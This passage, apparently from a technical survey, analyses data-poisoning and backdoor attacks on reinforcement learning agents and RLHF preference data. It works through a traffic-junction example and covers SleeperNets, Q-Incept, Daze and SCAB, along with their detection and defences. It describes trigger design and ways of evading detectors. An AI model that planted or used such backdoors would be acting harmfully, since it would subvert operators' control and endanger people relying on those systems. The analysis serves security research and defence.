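A false reward can affect decisions in states that look nothing like the one in the altered row, because the value of each action includes the value of the states that follow. In ordinary classification, a wrong label on a photograph mainly affects how the program labels similar photographs.

Suppose the junction controller can hold or switch, and either choice brings an immediate reward of −10. Holding leads to a state worth −50 and switching to a state worth −40. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding is worth −10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −55 and switching is worth −10 + 0.9 × (−40) = −46, so the controller switches. Now suppose an attacker adds 11 to the rewards recorded for the best action in the state that follows holding. That state now appears to be worth −39 and holding appears to be worth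 −45.1, so the controller holds. An operator who looked up the records for this decision would find them all accurate.

A false bonus $b$ that the agent expects to collect at every later step adds up to $b/(1-\gamma)$. The total is $2b$ with the discount factor of 0.5 used for new items at Taobao, $10b$ with 0.9, and $5{,}000b$ with the 0.9998 that Meta used for its bidder. This build-up explains the factor $(1-\gamma)$ in the lower bound of Ma and colleagues. If the agent gives substantial weight to distant rewards, the attacker may need only a much smaller change.

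Offline training makes such errors harder to correct. If an agent that learns in service overrated holding, it would hold, observe the queue growing, and could then revise its estimate. An offline learner never tries the action during training, so nothing in its training contradicts the false reward.

### Attacks on larger offline learners

More recent attacks target neural networks trained on large datasets, where nobody can solve for the best attack exactly. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on rare behaviour. A driving dataset, for example, contains many stretches of straight driving and few turns, so an attacker who corrupts the turns can do a lot of harm with few changes. The attack groups similar state-action pairs, describes each five-step sequence by the groups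 it passes through, and finds the rarest patterns. It then slightly alters the observations and actions in those sequences so that they resemble common patterns.

The theory behind the attack concerns coverage, which is how well the data represent what the learned policy will do. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often that policy takes an action in a state and how often that state-action pair appears in the data. For sequences of $\ell$ steps, the ratio can reach $C^\ell$, so if $C$ is 2, it can reach 32 over five steps. The bound on the error in the learned values grows in proportion to this ratio, but the actual error may grow more slowly.

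Zhou and colleagues altered 1 per cent of the rows in datasets for three simulated robots and the driving simulator Carla. They limited each change to 5 per cent of the largest number in the observation or action. The table shows the agents' average rewards before and after poisoning for two of the four learning methods. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates action values and lowers its estimates for actions that the data don't cover. Behavioural cloning just imitates the logged actions.

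| Task | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,132 → 438 | 744 → 107 |
| Hopper | 3,158 → 380 | 3,450 → 384 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,822 → 626 | 4,017 → 516 |
| Carla | 191 → 61 | 384 → 128 |

The average loss across all four methods was 83 per cent, rising to 89 per cent when the attack altered 5 per cent of the rows. Behavioural cloning lost about as much as CQL even though it doesn't estimate values, so errors spreading through value estimates can't be the main reason for the damage. Losing the examples of rare behaviour is a more likely explanation, since it would harm both methods.

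These losses need replication, because Zhou and colleagues used one random seed per simulator and offline training can give quite different results between seeds. Some of the losses are also surprisingly large. In one test on Walker2D, the attacker could reach only 1 per cent of the data and poisoned 5 per cent, which must mean 5 per cent of that 1 per cent, or about 500 of a million steps. CQL still lost 73 per cent of its reward.

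Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to divide a fixed amount of change between rows. They use the temporal-difference error $\delta_i$ of each row, which is the gap between the value that the learner predicts and the value implied by the row's reward and next state. Rows with large errors have more influence on training. If $\epsilon_i$ is the size of the change to row $i$, the attacker maximises

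$$\sum_i|\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_i\epsilon_i^2\le c$$

The best solution makes each change proportional to the row's error. Suppose two rows have errors of 7 and 1, and $c$ is 1. Equal changes of 0.71 give a total of 5.7, while changes of 0.99 and 0.14 give 7.1. This total only approximates the harm to the policy, because the derivation drops a term that would take too much computation for a neural network.

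The next table gives their Walker2D results, averaged over five seeds, for the most damaging budget setting. The columns run from the simplest attack to the full method. BCQ and BEAR keep the policy close to the logged actions, and IQL avoids estimating the value of actions absent from the data.

| Learner | Clean | Random noise | Harmful changes to random rows | Same-sized changes to high-error rows | Changes proportional to error |
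|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Most of the damage comes from choosing harmful changes and applying them to influential rows. Dividing the budget unequally adds less, and at one setting for CQL it did slightly worse than equal changes, although Qiu and colleagues claim that it always did better. IQL lost only a third of its return, so the choice of learner can matter more than refinements to the attack. The paper reports results only for Walker2D.

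The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. In the budget study, CQL lost 28 per cent at the weakest setting, which appears to change 10 per cent of the rows by 0.05. Zhou and colleagues report a loss of 86 per cent on the same task from changing 1 per cent of the rows by up to 5 per cent. The studies measure the size of a change differently and may have used different versions of the data, which could explain part of the gap.

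### Reversing preference labels

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the offline version, they collect the comparisons first and train on the stored file. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to do this, raises the probability of each preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a reference policy.

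Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who reverses some of the labels. They analyse log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of its features and are much simpler than a full language model. For these policies, reversing label $i$ changes the training gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by

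$$v_i=o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(s_i,a_i)-\psi(s_i,a_i')\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on which response the person preferred, $\psi$ gives the features of a response to the prompt $s_i$, and $\beta$ is a training setting. The current weights don't appear in the formula, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the effect of every reversal before training begins.

The attacker then needs a set of label reversals whose effects cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ that would push the policy away from the target. Suppose $g^\dagger$ is (3, −1), and the available effects are (−1, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, 0). Reversing the labels that produce (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) cancels it exactly. With only (−1, 0) and (−2, 0), the attacker could not cancel the second component and would have to choose another target. Ma and colleagues' attack always works because it can change a reward to any value, whereas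 a preference label can only be reversed.

An exact attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ reversals, which is five if the gradient has length 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The gradient is a sum over all the comparisons, so its length and the minimum number of reversals tend to grow with the dataset, as the number of edits did in the example with A and B. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues, in which an attacker who can only add comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset.

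Finding the smallest set of reversals is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed one search method for small datasets and a faster one for larger ones. They tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 7 of 50 comparisons reversed in one test and 10 of 401 in the other. Both methods found all seven reversals in the smaller test. Measured by the total difference in response probabilities, the policy trained on the altered labels was about 0.22 from the clean policy and about 0.01 from the target.

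The researchers built each test by choosing which labels to reverse and using the resulting policy as the target. The results therefore show that the methods can find an attack known to exist, but not how often an attacker could reach a policy they wanted. The distances also don't measure how much worse the responses became.

### Training that tolerates some poisoned data

The calculation for actions A and B also gives the defender a guarantee that the learner will still choose A if an attacker can edit at most 19 rewards, whichever ones the attacker picks. This guarantee holds for the ordinary learner, with no change to its training. With many states and a neural network, nobody can work out the effect of every possible edit in this way, so defenders have to change the training.

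One approach is to make the estimates less sensitive to bad rows. Xuezhou Zhang and others did this in 2021 for a standard value-learning algorithm, with guarantees that hold with high probability. The guarantees assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, which would be hard to establish for traffic.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the influence of any one record. It assigns each trajectory, a complete logged sequence of steps, to one of several groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the trajectory itself. It trains a separate policy on each group, and the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore affects only one policy. Replacing one can affect two, because it counts as a removal and an addition.

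Suppose 50 policies vote, 32 for holding and 18 for switching. An attacker who controls six of them can at most narrow the vote to 26 against 24, so the controller still holds. Control of a seventh could force a tie. Adding or removing any six trajectories, or replacing any three, is therefore certain not to change the action, however large the changes within a trajectory are.

COPA provides two kinds of certificate. The first guarantees that the agent will take the same action in a given state as it would have taken after training on clean data. This covers the haulage firm's goal of causing one wrong action, but it doesn't guarantee that the action is good. The second gives a minimum total reward, which COPA finds by following every course of events that the attacker could cause. This certificate assumes that each action has a predictable result and that every run starts from the same state,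 assumptions that don't hold at a road junction.

The certificates are expressed as a number of trajectories rather than a percentage, and the number of groups limits how high that number can be. With 50 groups, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only 24 additions or removals, or 0.24 per cent of a dataset of 10,000 trajectories. More groups raise the limit, but each policy then learns from less data. An attack that makes small changes in many trajectories quickly reaches the limit. The attack by Zhou and colleagues alters 10,000 steps of a million in sequences of five, which could affect up to 2,000 trajectories. COPA also requires a fixed list of possible actions, so it wouldn't apply directly to the robots in that study.

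Wu, Li and colleagues tried to strengthen close votes by pooling the votes from several recent states. The table shows the average reward on clean data for 50 policies trained with a standard algorithm, DQN, in two Atari games and a motorway simulator.

| Environment | Current state only | Last four states | Flexible window of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
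| Highway | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

Pooling helps a little in Freeway, where the best action tends to stay the same from one step to the next, and gives stronger certificates. In Breakout and Highway the best action changes quickly, so using old votes leads to worse actions. Pooling over four states cut the reward by about three-quarters in Breakout and by more than half in Highway, and the certificates were often weaker. All three versions require the operator to train 50 policies instead of one.

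*Multi-level certified defense against poisoning attacks in offline reinforcement learning* (2025) later extended certification with a method that, according to Qiu and colleagues, guarantees performance when part of the data is corrupt.

### Whether the owner would notice

An owner who inspects the data might find the poisoned rows before training. Published papers on these attacks mostly define stealth as making a small change and rarely test whether anyone could detect it, so they provide little evidence that the poisoned rows would escape inspection.

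Ma and colleagues define stealth as a small total change to the rewards, and none of their four main experiments includes a filter on the rewards. Qiu and colleagues claim that their changes escape statistical and spectral detectors, but they report no detection test. Their method could make detection easier, because it puts the largest changes into a few rows, where a check on individual values might find them. Yang and colleagues aim to reverse as few labels as possible, and their main experiments don't include a filter either.

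Zhou and colleagues limit both the number of rows they alter and the size of each change. They also tested a detector called GradCon on the poisoned data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad rows a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 12.5 per cent on the poisoned data and 12.0 per cent on clean data, which contained no poison. This suggests that GradCon doesn't work on this kind of data, so its failure is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

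A more realistic filter would use what the owner knows about the process. For example, a car at the junction can't move 200 metres in ten seconds in heavy traffic, and the next observation in one row should match the current observation in the following row. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking sequences for consistency as a possible defence, but they didn't test it against their attack. An attacker who knew about the check could try to keep neighbouring rows consistent, but this would limit the changes they could make and might reduce the damage.

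For preference labels, the owner could ask people to judge some of the comparisons again. A random sample of ten would include at least one reversed label about 81 per cent of the time if 7 of 50 were reversed, but only about 23 per cent of the time if 10 of 401 were. A single disagreement would be weak evidence of tampering, because honest people often prefer different responses.

Simple averages can reveal some attacks. Suppose the owner knows from earlier months that A usually earns 0.7 and B 0.5. With 100 rows each, chance alone typically moves an average by about 0.05. An attacker who made all 21 edits to A would lower its average by 0.21, to 0.49. That drop is about four times the usual variation, so the owner would have good reason to investigate. Splitting the edits between the actions moves the averages to 0.59 and 0.60. Each shift is only about twice the usual variation, and a change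 in traffic could easily explain it. The comparison also depends on the earlier months being clean. If the attacker can also alter those records, or the ones the operator uses to test the new controller, the averages will match and the check will miss the attack.

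## Backdoors that a trigger activates

A backdoor makes a policy misbehave only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. This makes it harder to notice than most of the poisoned policies in the previous section, which performed badly all the time. Suppose the haulage firm tampers with the junction's training data so that the controller learns to switch the lights whenever five vehicles on the side road report positions that all end in 37 centimetres. The controller still handles ordinary traffic as well as before. When the firm wants a green light for its lorries, their radios send positions with that ending.

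### Attack success and stealth

Rathbun and others have refined the definition of a backdoor over several papers. In the newest, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, give the attacker two objectives. Attack success means that the agent takes the attacker's target action when the trigger is present. Stealth means that without the trigger, the agent earns the same return as one trained on clean data. For an agent with a fixed list of actions, the objectives are

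$$\text{success: }\ \max_{\pi^+}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))\right]\qquad\qquad\text{stealth: }\ \min_{\pi^+}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\left|V_{\pi^+}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the poisoned policy, $\pi$ the clean one, $a^+$ the target action and $\delta(s)$ the state $s$ with the trigger added. $V$ is the expected return in the original, untampered problem, and both averages are over all states of that problem. If the trigger makes the junction controller switch with certainty in three-quarters of states and with probability 0.6 in the rest, the success rate is 0.9. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the first objective is instead to keep the average distance from the target action small. The second objective covers only return, so an attack can meet it and still leave strange values in the training data.

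A backdoor can look like spoofing, since the trigger often reaches the agent as a false observation. To distinguish the two, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, require that the trigger have little effect on a normally trained agent. In Breakout, their normal agent survived an average of 723 consecutive frames containing the trigger before losing a life, while the poisoned agents survived between 20 and 26. The weakness therefore came from the poisoned training, whereas spoofing exploits weaknesses the agent already has.

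According to the NIST classification, a backdoor attack requires influence over both training and later inputs. Influence over the inputs may be much easier to get, and at the junction it takes five radios. The same person doesn't need to have both kinds of influence, because a backdoor works for any opponent who knows about it (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026, *Fox in the Henhouse*).

### Why false rewards make the target action optimal

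The attacker has to make the target action look best to the learner whenever the trigger is present. Suppose rewards at the junction always lie between −10 and 0, and the firm wants the controller to switch in a state where it should hold. The discounted future rewards are worth −54 after switching and −36 after holding.

The simplest attack replaces the reward in triggered states with $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. With $c = 1$, switching is worth −53 and holding −37, so the controller still holds. The attack works here only if $2c$ exceeds 18, the difference between the two actions before $c$ is counted, so $c$ must be above 9.

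A larger bonus $c$ doesn't always help the attacker. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) give an example where refusing the target action lets the agent survive and collect the bonus in later triggered states. Raising the bonus also makes refusal more attractive, and the attack fails at any $c$ if the discount factor is above 0.5. In another example, the agent learns to take a slow route because it passes through more states where the bonus may appear. That attack isn't stealthy, because the agent takes the slow route even when no trigger is present.

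SleeperNets, the attack they propose, instead adjusts each false reward to cancel the future. In a triggered state, the reward for action $a$ is 1 if $a$ is the target and 0 otherwise, minus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. The action value is then

$$Q(\delta(s),a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]-\gamma V(s')+\gamma V(s')\right]=\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. At the junction, the false rewards would be 55 for switching and 36 for holding, which leave total values of 1 and 0. However harmful the target action is, the learner now prefers it. A second correction, to the reward one step earlier, keeps the trigger from changing the value of the normal state before it. Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy for the altered problem takes the target action under the trigger and is also best for the original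 problem without it. A neural network only approximates that policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee success in practice.

A reward of 55 would be easy to notice at a junction where no reward is above 0. If the attacker stays within the real range, the strongest attack on rewards alone gives switching 0 and holding −10. The totals are then −54 for switching and −46 for holding, so the controller holds.

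Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this limit by also changing the recorded action. The attacker finds a record in which the controller held the green and traffic cleared well, then adds the trigger to the observation, changes "hold" to "switch" and sets the reward to 0. The learner credits switching with the good outcome, so switching appears to be worth −36. In triggered records where holding turned out badly, the attacker leaves the action alone and sets the reward to −10, so holding appears to be worth at most −46. Every reward is plausible, and the controller learns to switch when the trigger appears.

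The false actions could still reveal the attack. At the junction, the next observation would show that the lights had not changed, so an operator could find the altered rows by comparing the log with the signal hardware's own records.

### Acting inside the loop or editing stored experience

An attacker inside the interaction loop changes what the agent receives while it is acting, so they must decide whether to show the trigger, and what false reward to give, before seeing what follows. An attacker who edits stored experience waits until the episode is over, when the later rewards are known and can be added up to give the estimate of $V(s')$ that SleeperNets needs. The inception attack, Q-Incept, also has to wait until then, because it must find decisions that turned out well. It finds these decisions by training its own network to estimate action values from the agent's experience.

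In 2024, the SleeperNets paper argued that attacking from inside the training loop and editing stored experience require the same access, because either attacker has already broken into the machine that trains the agent. Two years later, the simulator paper by Rathbun and colleagues judged editing stored experience to be more demanding, since it often requires malware that can reach the training machine's memory. Someone who supplies a simulator is inside the loop without breaking into anything. This comparison applies to agents that train as they act. In offline training, the stored experience is a file, and an attacker may only need to publish it.

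### Four attacks from 2019 to 2025

The four attacks in the table are the main developments in this research. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or rows that the attacker altered.

| Attack | Access during training | Poisoning rate | Effect of the trigger | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL (2019) | Observations and rewards inside the loop, and in one version actions | From 0.025% | Target action 99–100% of the time | Close to a clean agent's |
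| BAFFLE (2022) | A fixed dataset only | 10% | Return falls by 47–65% | 3.4% lower on average |
| SleeperNets (2024) | Stored observations and rewards | At most 0.005–0.5% | Target action 100% of the time | At least 96.5% of a clean agent's |
| Q-Incept (2024, published 2025) | Stored observations, actions and rewards, kept within the normal reward range | 0.1–10% | Target action 62–100% of the time | Similar to the two older attacks' in most tests |

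TrojDRL was the first of these attacks. Kiourti and colleagues added a three-by-three-pixel patch to 20,000 of 80 million training frames and set the reward in those frames to 1 or −1. Their stronger attacker also forced the agent to take the target action in half of the altered frames. The weaker attacker could only reward that action when the agent happened to choose it, yet did about as much damage in Breakout. The paper covered six Atari games, but the attack's results depend on the task. In the SleeperNets experiments, the weaker version of TrojDRL succeeded only 57 per cent of the time in Highway Merge, a motorway-driving simulation. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time in a car-racing game, but the agent's normal return fell to about a quarter of a clean agent's.

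Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed the need to touch the training process with *BAFFLE*, an attack that poisons only the dataset. They first trained an agent on the dataset to earn as little reward as possible. They then replaced a tenth of the rows with false ones that combined the trigger, that agent's bad action and a reward higher than three-quarters of the real ones. Anyone who trained on the poisoned dataset could get the backdoor, and none of the nine offline algorithms they tested was immune.

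They measured lost return rather than how often the agent took the bad action, so their results are not success rates. The timing of the trigger mattered. In three robot tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, showing it for 20 steps in a row cut the return by 54 to 65 per cent. Showing it on every tenth step, about 100 times in all, cut the return by only 36 to 60 per cent. A robot can probably recover more easily from one bad movement than from twenty in a row.

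SleeperNets had a 100 per cent success rate in all six of its test environments, but it relied on unlimited rewards. The next table, from the paper on inception, shows success rates when every attack had to keep its rewards within the normal range. CAGE-2 simulates defending a computer network.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
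| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Without changing the recorded actions, Q-Incept succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on CAGE-2. Breakout is easy to poison because a player can stand still for several frames without losing anything, so the target action does little harm. Highway Merge is hard to poison because all its rewards are positive, so the attacker has no penalty to impose, and because a crash ends the episode at once. Even with a tenth of the data poisoned, Q-Incept's success on Highway Merge varied widely between training runs.

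Rathbun and colleagues describe Q-Incept's normal returns as better than or comparable to those of the other attacks, but this is doubtful for Pac-Man. At the lower of two poisoning rates, the agent with the Q-Incept backdoor averaged 457 points without the trigger, compared with 585 for the agent with the SleeperNets backdoor.

Attacks published in 2026 need even less access. Daze works through a simulator without access to the rewards, and SCAB works through another agent's legal moves.

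### Whether testing before release would reveal a backdoor

Ordinary testing can expose a backdoor only if the tests include the trigger, the backdoor lowers the normal return, or the trigger looks strange enough to raise an alarm.

Attackers choose triggers that don't normally occur, so testers who only watch the agent in normal conditions are unlikely to see one. In one robot-car task, the SleeperNets trigger was four vases around the car, in an environment that had only one. At the junction, if the last two digits of each position are random, five given vehicles all report the chosen ending once in 10 billion decisions on average. At the controller's pace, testers could wait more than 3,000 years for that to happen.

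Testers can search for triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes searching the moves of another agent in the environment for sequences that lower the tested agent's return. This makes the first premise more plausible for triggers that do serious harm. The firm's trigger might add only a few seconds of waiting at the junction, so a search guided by return could easily miss it. The search could also find an adversarial policy, which beats an agent that nobody has poisoned.

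The normal return is an even weaker clue, since the attacker tries to keep it unchanged. BAFFLE lowered it by 0.3 per cent in one robot task and 9.6 per cent in another. One algorithm lost about 35 per cent, though its results are known to vary a lot on that task. To notice a small fall, the operator needs several agents trained on data known to be clean, which a buyer of a finished policy rarely has. SleeperNets' lowest average was 96.5 per cent of a clean agent's return, but the standard deviation on that task was 25 percentage points, so a fall of a few points would look like ordinary variation.

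The attacker may also be able to adjust how visible the backdoor is. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) studies attackers who edit a trained network directly, and bounds how much their edits change normal return. Smaller weights between normal inputs and the planted pathway make the backdoor harder to detect from performance.

A person could spot a trigger such as the patch in the corner of an Atari screen, and a program could flag the four vases. But for its three robot tasks, BAFFLE's trigger set three velocity readings to their median values in the clean data, so checking each reading separately would reveal nothing unusual. Earlier work cited in the SleeperNets paper planted backdoors in agents with memory, which kept misbehaving after the trigger had gone, so an operator who inspected only the observation during a bad action would miss the cause.

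Attackers still need a trigger that rarely appears in normal data. Otherwise, clean records would contradict the poisoned ones, and testers would come across the trigger. The proofs for SleeperNets assume that the trigger never appears in normal states, although the attack can work if it appears rarely. A detector that examines combinations of readings might therefore catch triggers that a check on single values would miss.

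### Detection and removal

Some methods search the training data for poisoned records. Activation clustering groups records by the network's internal response to them, on the assumption that poisoned ones will form a separate group. It failed on TrojDRL because so few records were poisoned. When Kiourti and colleagues raised the share to 10 per cent, the method still merged poisoned records with clean ones unless they set it to find three groups, which a defender would have had no reason to do. Against BAFFLE, activation clustering and a related method that detects statistical outliers had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34 across four tasks.

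Neural Cleanse needs only the trained network. For each action, it searches for a small change to the input that makes the network choose that action. It recovered something close to the real trigger from a TrojDRL agent with one target action. It failed when the trigger made the agent act at random, because there was no single target action. It also failed to recover BAFFLE's triggers.

Checking the range of rewards is easy and stops more attacks than these methods do. Rathbun and colleagues recorded false rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in Q*bert, where real ones run from 0 to 1. A rule that flags anything outside the range would catch them without false alarms. Clipping rewards to the range is enough to make SleeperNets almost useless in Highway Merge, but neither flagging nor clipping stops Q-Incept.

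Further training on clean data, the obvious way to remove a backdoor, barely helped BAFFLE's agents. Their performance under the trigger rose by 8.1 per cent in the best task and fell by 0.9 per cent in the worst. Clean data contains no triggered states, so training on it does little to change how the agent acts in them.

Another approach cleans the agent's observations without changing the agent. In a method by Bharti and colleagues, the defender learns the main patterns in a sample of clean observations and removes whatever doesn't fit them. With the best setting, this cut Q-Incept's success rate in Q*bert to 18 per cent while keeping the return high. The attacker then ran the trigger through the same procedure and trained the backdoor to respond to what remained. After that, no setting both stopped the attack and preserved the return. The attacker has to know about the defence before training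 ends, so the defence may still help an operator who adds it later or keeps its details secret. Rathbun and colleagues say that BIRD, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, has the same weakness, but this experiment tested only observation cleaning.

According to *BehaviorGuard* (2026), two other methods detect backdoors but can't remove them, while BIRD and two similar methods do both but depend on abnormal rewards and compute-intensive retraining. *BehaviorGuard* proposes monitoring a deployed agent for drift in its behaviour, which requires neither rewards nor knowledge of the trigger. This suits a trigger that causes many odd actions better than one that makes a traffic light turn green early once.

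The range of backdoors available for testing detectors is also narrow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes how the programme's evaluation team built poisoned reinforcement learning agents as possible test cases. The team had early successes with simple tasks, but mixed results with groups of agents and with "treacherous turns", in which an agent behaves well for a time and then changes.

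## Supply-chain compromise of simulators, policies, data and code

An operator installs a supplier's component and runs it, so a hostile supplier can plant a backdoor without ever touching the operator's computers.

### What an operator takes from others

The table lists what the operator of a learning agent commonly gets from someone else. The reward model is a trained program that scores behaviour, which developers of language models often use in place of a written formula.

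| Component | What a hostile supplier could alter | What the operator could see | Does an image classifier have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator or task environment | What the agent observes and what its actions do | Actions that lack their usual effect, if someone looks for them; the code, if it is open | No |
| Opponent or partner agent | Its moves, and so which of the agent's habits pay off | All of its moves, each of them legal | No |
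| Pretrained policy | The network's parameters, or code hidden in the file | How the policy behaves in tests; the parameters reveal little | Yes |
| Dataset and labels | Observations, actions, rewards or preferences | Every row, though few people read them all | Yes, without actions and rewards |
| Reward model | The score for a chosen behaviour | The scores, which people can compare with their own judgement | No |
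| Training library | How the program stores experience and updates the policy | The source code, if anyone reads it | Yes, without the store of experience |
| Cloud training | Any of the above, and the finished policy | Little, unless the operator repeats the training elsewhere | Yes |

A simulator, opponent or reward model responds to what the agent does, so a malicious one can reward or punish particular choices throughout training. The photographs used to train an image classifier, by contrast, don't change in response to its predictions.

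Shrinking a pretrained policy to run on a small computer, such as the one in the roadside cabinet, carries a further risk. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites research on language models and object detectors in which reducing the precision of a model's parameters triggers harmful behaviour that the original file does not show. An operator who tested only the original file would miss it.

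### Daze: a simulator that overrides the agent

Rathbun and colleagues designed the Daze backdoor attack for a supplier who controls only the simulator. Common robot simulators, such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, receive an action and return the next state, and the operator's own code then calculates the reward. The supplier therefore can neither see nor change the rewards, whereas earlier backdoor attacks needed to do both.

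At random steps, the tampered simulator adds the trigger to the agent's observation. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again in the same state. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. The simulated physics stay correct, so the operator's code still calculates accurate rewards. The agent learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger, because random actions usually earn less than chosen ones.

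Let $m$ be the number of random steps, $r_k$ the reward at the $k$th of them and $s_m$ the state in which the agent regains control. In a triggered version of state $s$, the target action is the better choice whenever

$$V(s)\ >\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^m V(s_m)\right]$$

The left side is the return after the target action, and the right side is the return after any other action. Suppose the reward per step is −10 for good decisions at the junction and −14 for random ones, the discount factor is 0.9 and the simulator takes over for eight steps. The return is then −100 after the target action and −122.8 after any other action, even if the random switching doesn't leave longer queues. The simulator never carries out the target action when the trigger is present, so the controller gets no experience of the harm that action would do in real traffic.

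The proof assumes that if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, some other policy beats random choice in every state and earns a higher return than the first from every state. A junction with no traffic violates this assumption, because holding and switching are then equally good. Rathbun and colleagues still expect the attack to work if the agent can later reach a state where choosing at random lowers its return.

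Under this assumption, they proved that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and is also optimal in the untampered simulator. The second result follows largely from the first, since an agent that always takes the target action never goes through the random steps. As with SleeperNets, the proof doesn't guarantee success in practice.

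The table gives their results for five tasks with continuous actions. Success means that every part of the agent's action came within 0.2 of the target. The last two columns compare returns without the trigger.

| Task | Daze success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | Return with Daze | Return of a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
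| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0.0% | 65.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 99.8% | 65.5% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 393 | 441 |

The comparison with the older attacks is weaker evidence than it appears, because those attacks were designed for agents with a fixed list of actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. They suggest that a better adaptation may be needed. In four Atari games, where no adaptation was necessary, SleeperNets succeeded every time and Daze succeeded between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time, although Daze did not read or change the rewards as SleeperNets does.

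When the researchers cut the length of the punishment to an eighth, success on Hopper fell to 40 per cent. The effect on normal return was mostly small, though the Waiter agents earned 11 per cent less than clean ones on average and varied much more between training runs.

In the first three tasks, the trigger was an extra number at the end of the observation, which a user of a familiar simulator would probably notice. Those results show that the punishment works, but they aren't evidence that an operator would overlook the trigger.

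The punishment also leaves traces. After a target action, the simulator returns the same state instead of advancing, so two consecutive records show identical traffic except for the trigger. During the random steps, the simulated lights might switch even though the controller chose to hold. Rathbun and colleagues reply that developers often deliberately add random disturbances to observations and actions so that policies trained in simulation can cope with the real world. A hostile supplier could hide the attack among these disturbances, but the paper leaves the details to future work and doesn't test whether anyone would detect it.

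### From the simulator to a real robot

For the Intersection and Waiter tasks, Rathbun and colleagues built simulated rooms that closely matched their laboratory, trained agents in them, and moved the policies onto real robots equipped with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling.

In Intersection, a small wheeled robot has to let another robot cross first. With the foam in view, it drove forward and hit the other robot. In Waiter, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. With the foam in view, it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

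The paper describes these as the first backdoors in reinforcement learning to work on real robots. The evidence for this is videos and the speeds recorded in two runs of each task, one with the trigger and one without. The success rates above 92 per cent come from the simulated versions, although the paper's table lists them under "Real World Environments". Nobody has measured how often the trigger works on the physical robots, or in a building that doesn't resemble the simulator.

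### SCAB: an opponent that loses on purpose

In the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB) attack, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, the attacker supplies only an opponent for the agent to train against. The opponent makes only legal moves and sees only what any opponent would see.

The opponent usually plays to win, but at random moments it performs the trigger, which in the main experiments meant doing nothing for four steps. It then checks whether the agent responds with the planted behaviour, for instance by also doing nothing for four steps. If the agent does, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the agent's fist, and in Surround it runs into the nearest wall. The agent's rewards are accurate throughout, and from them it learns that standing still after the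 trigger leads to reward. Later, any opponent who knows the trigger can make the agent freeze.

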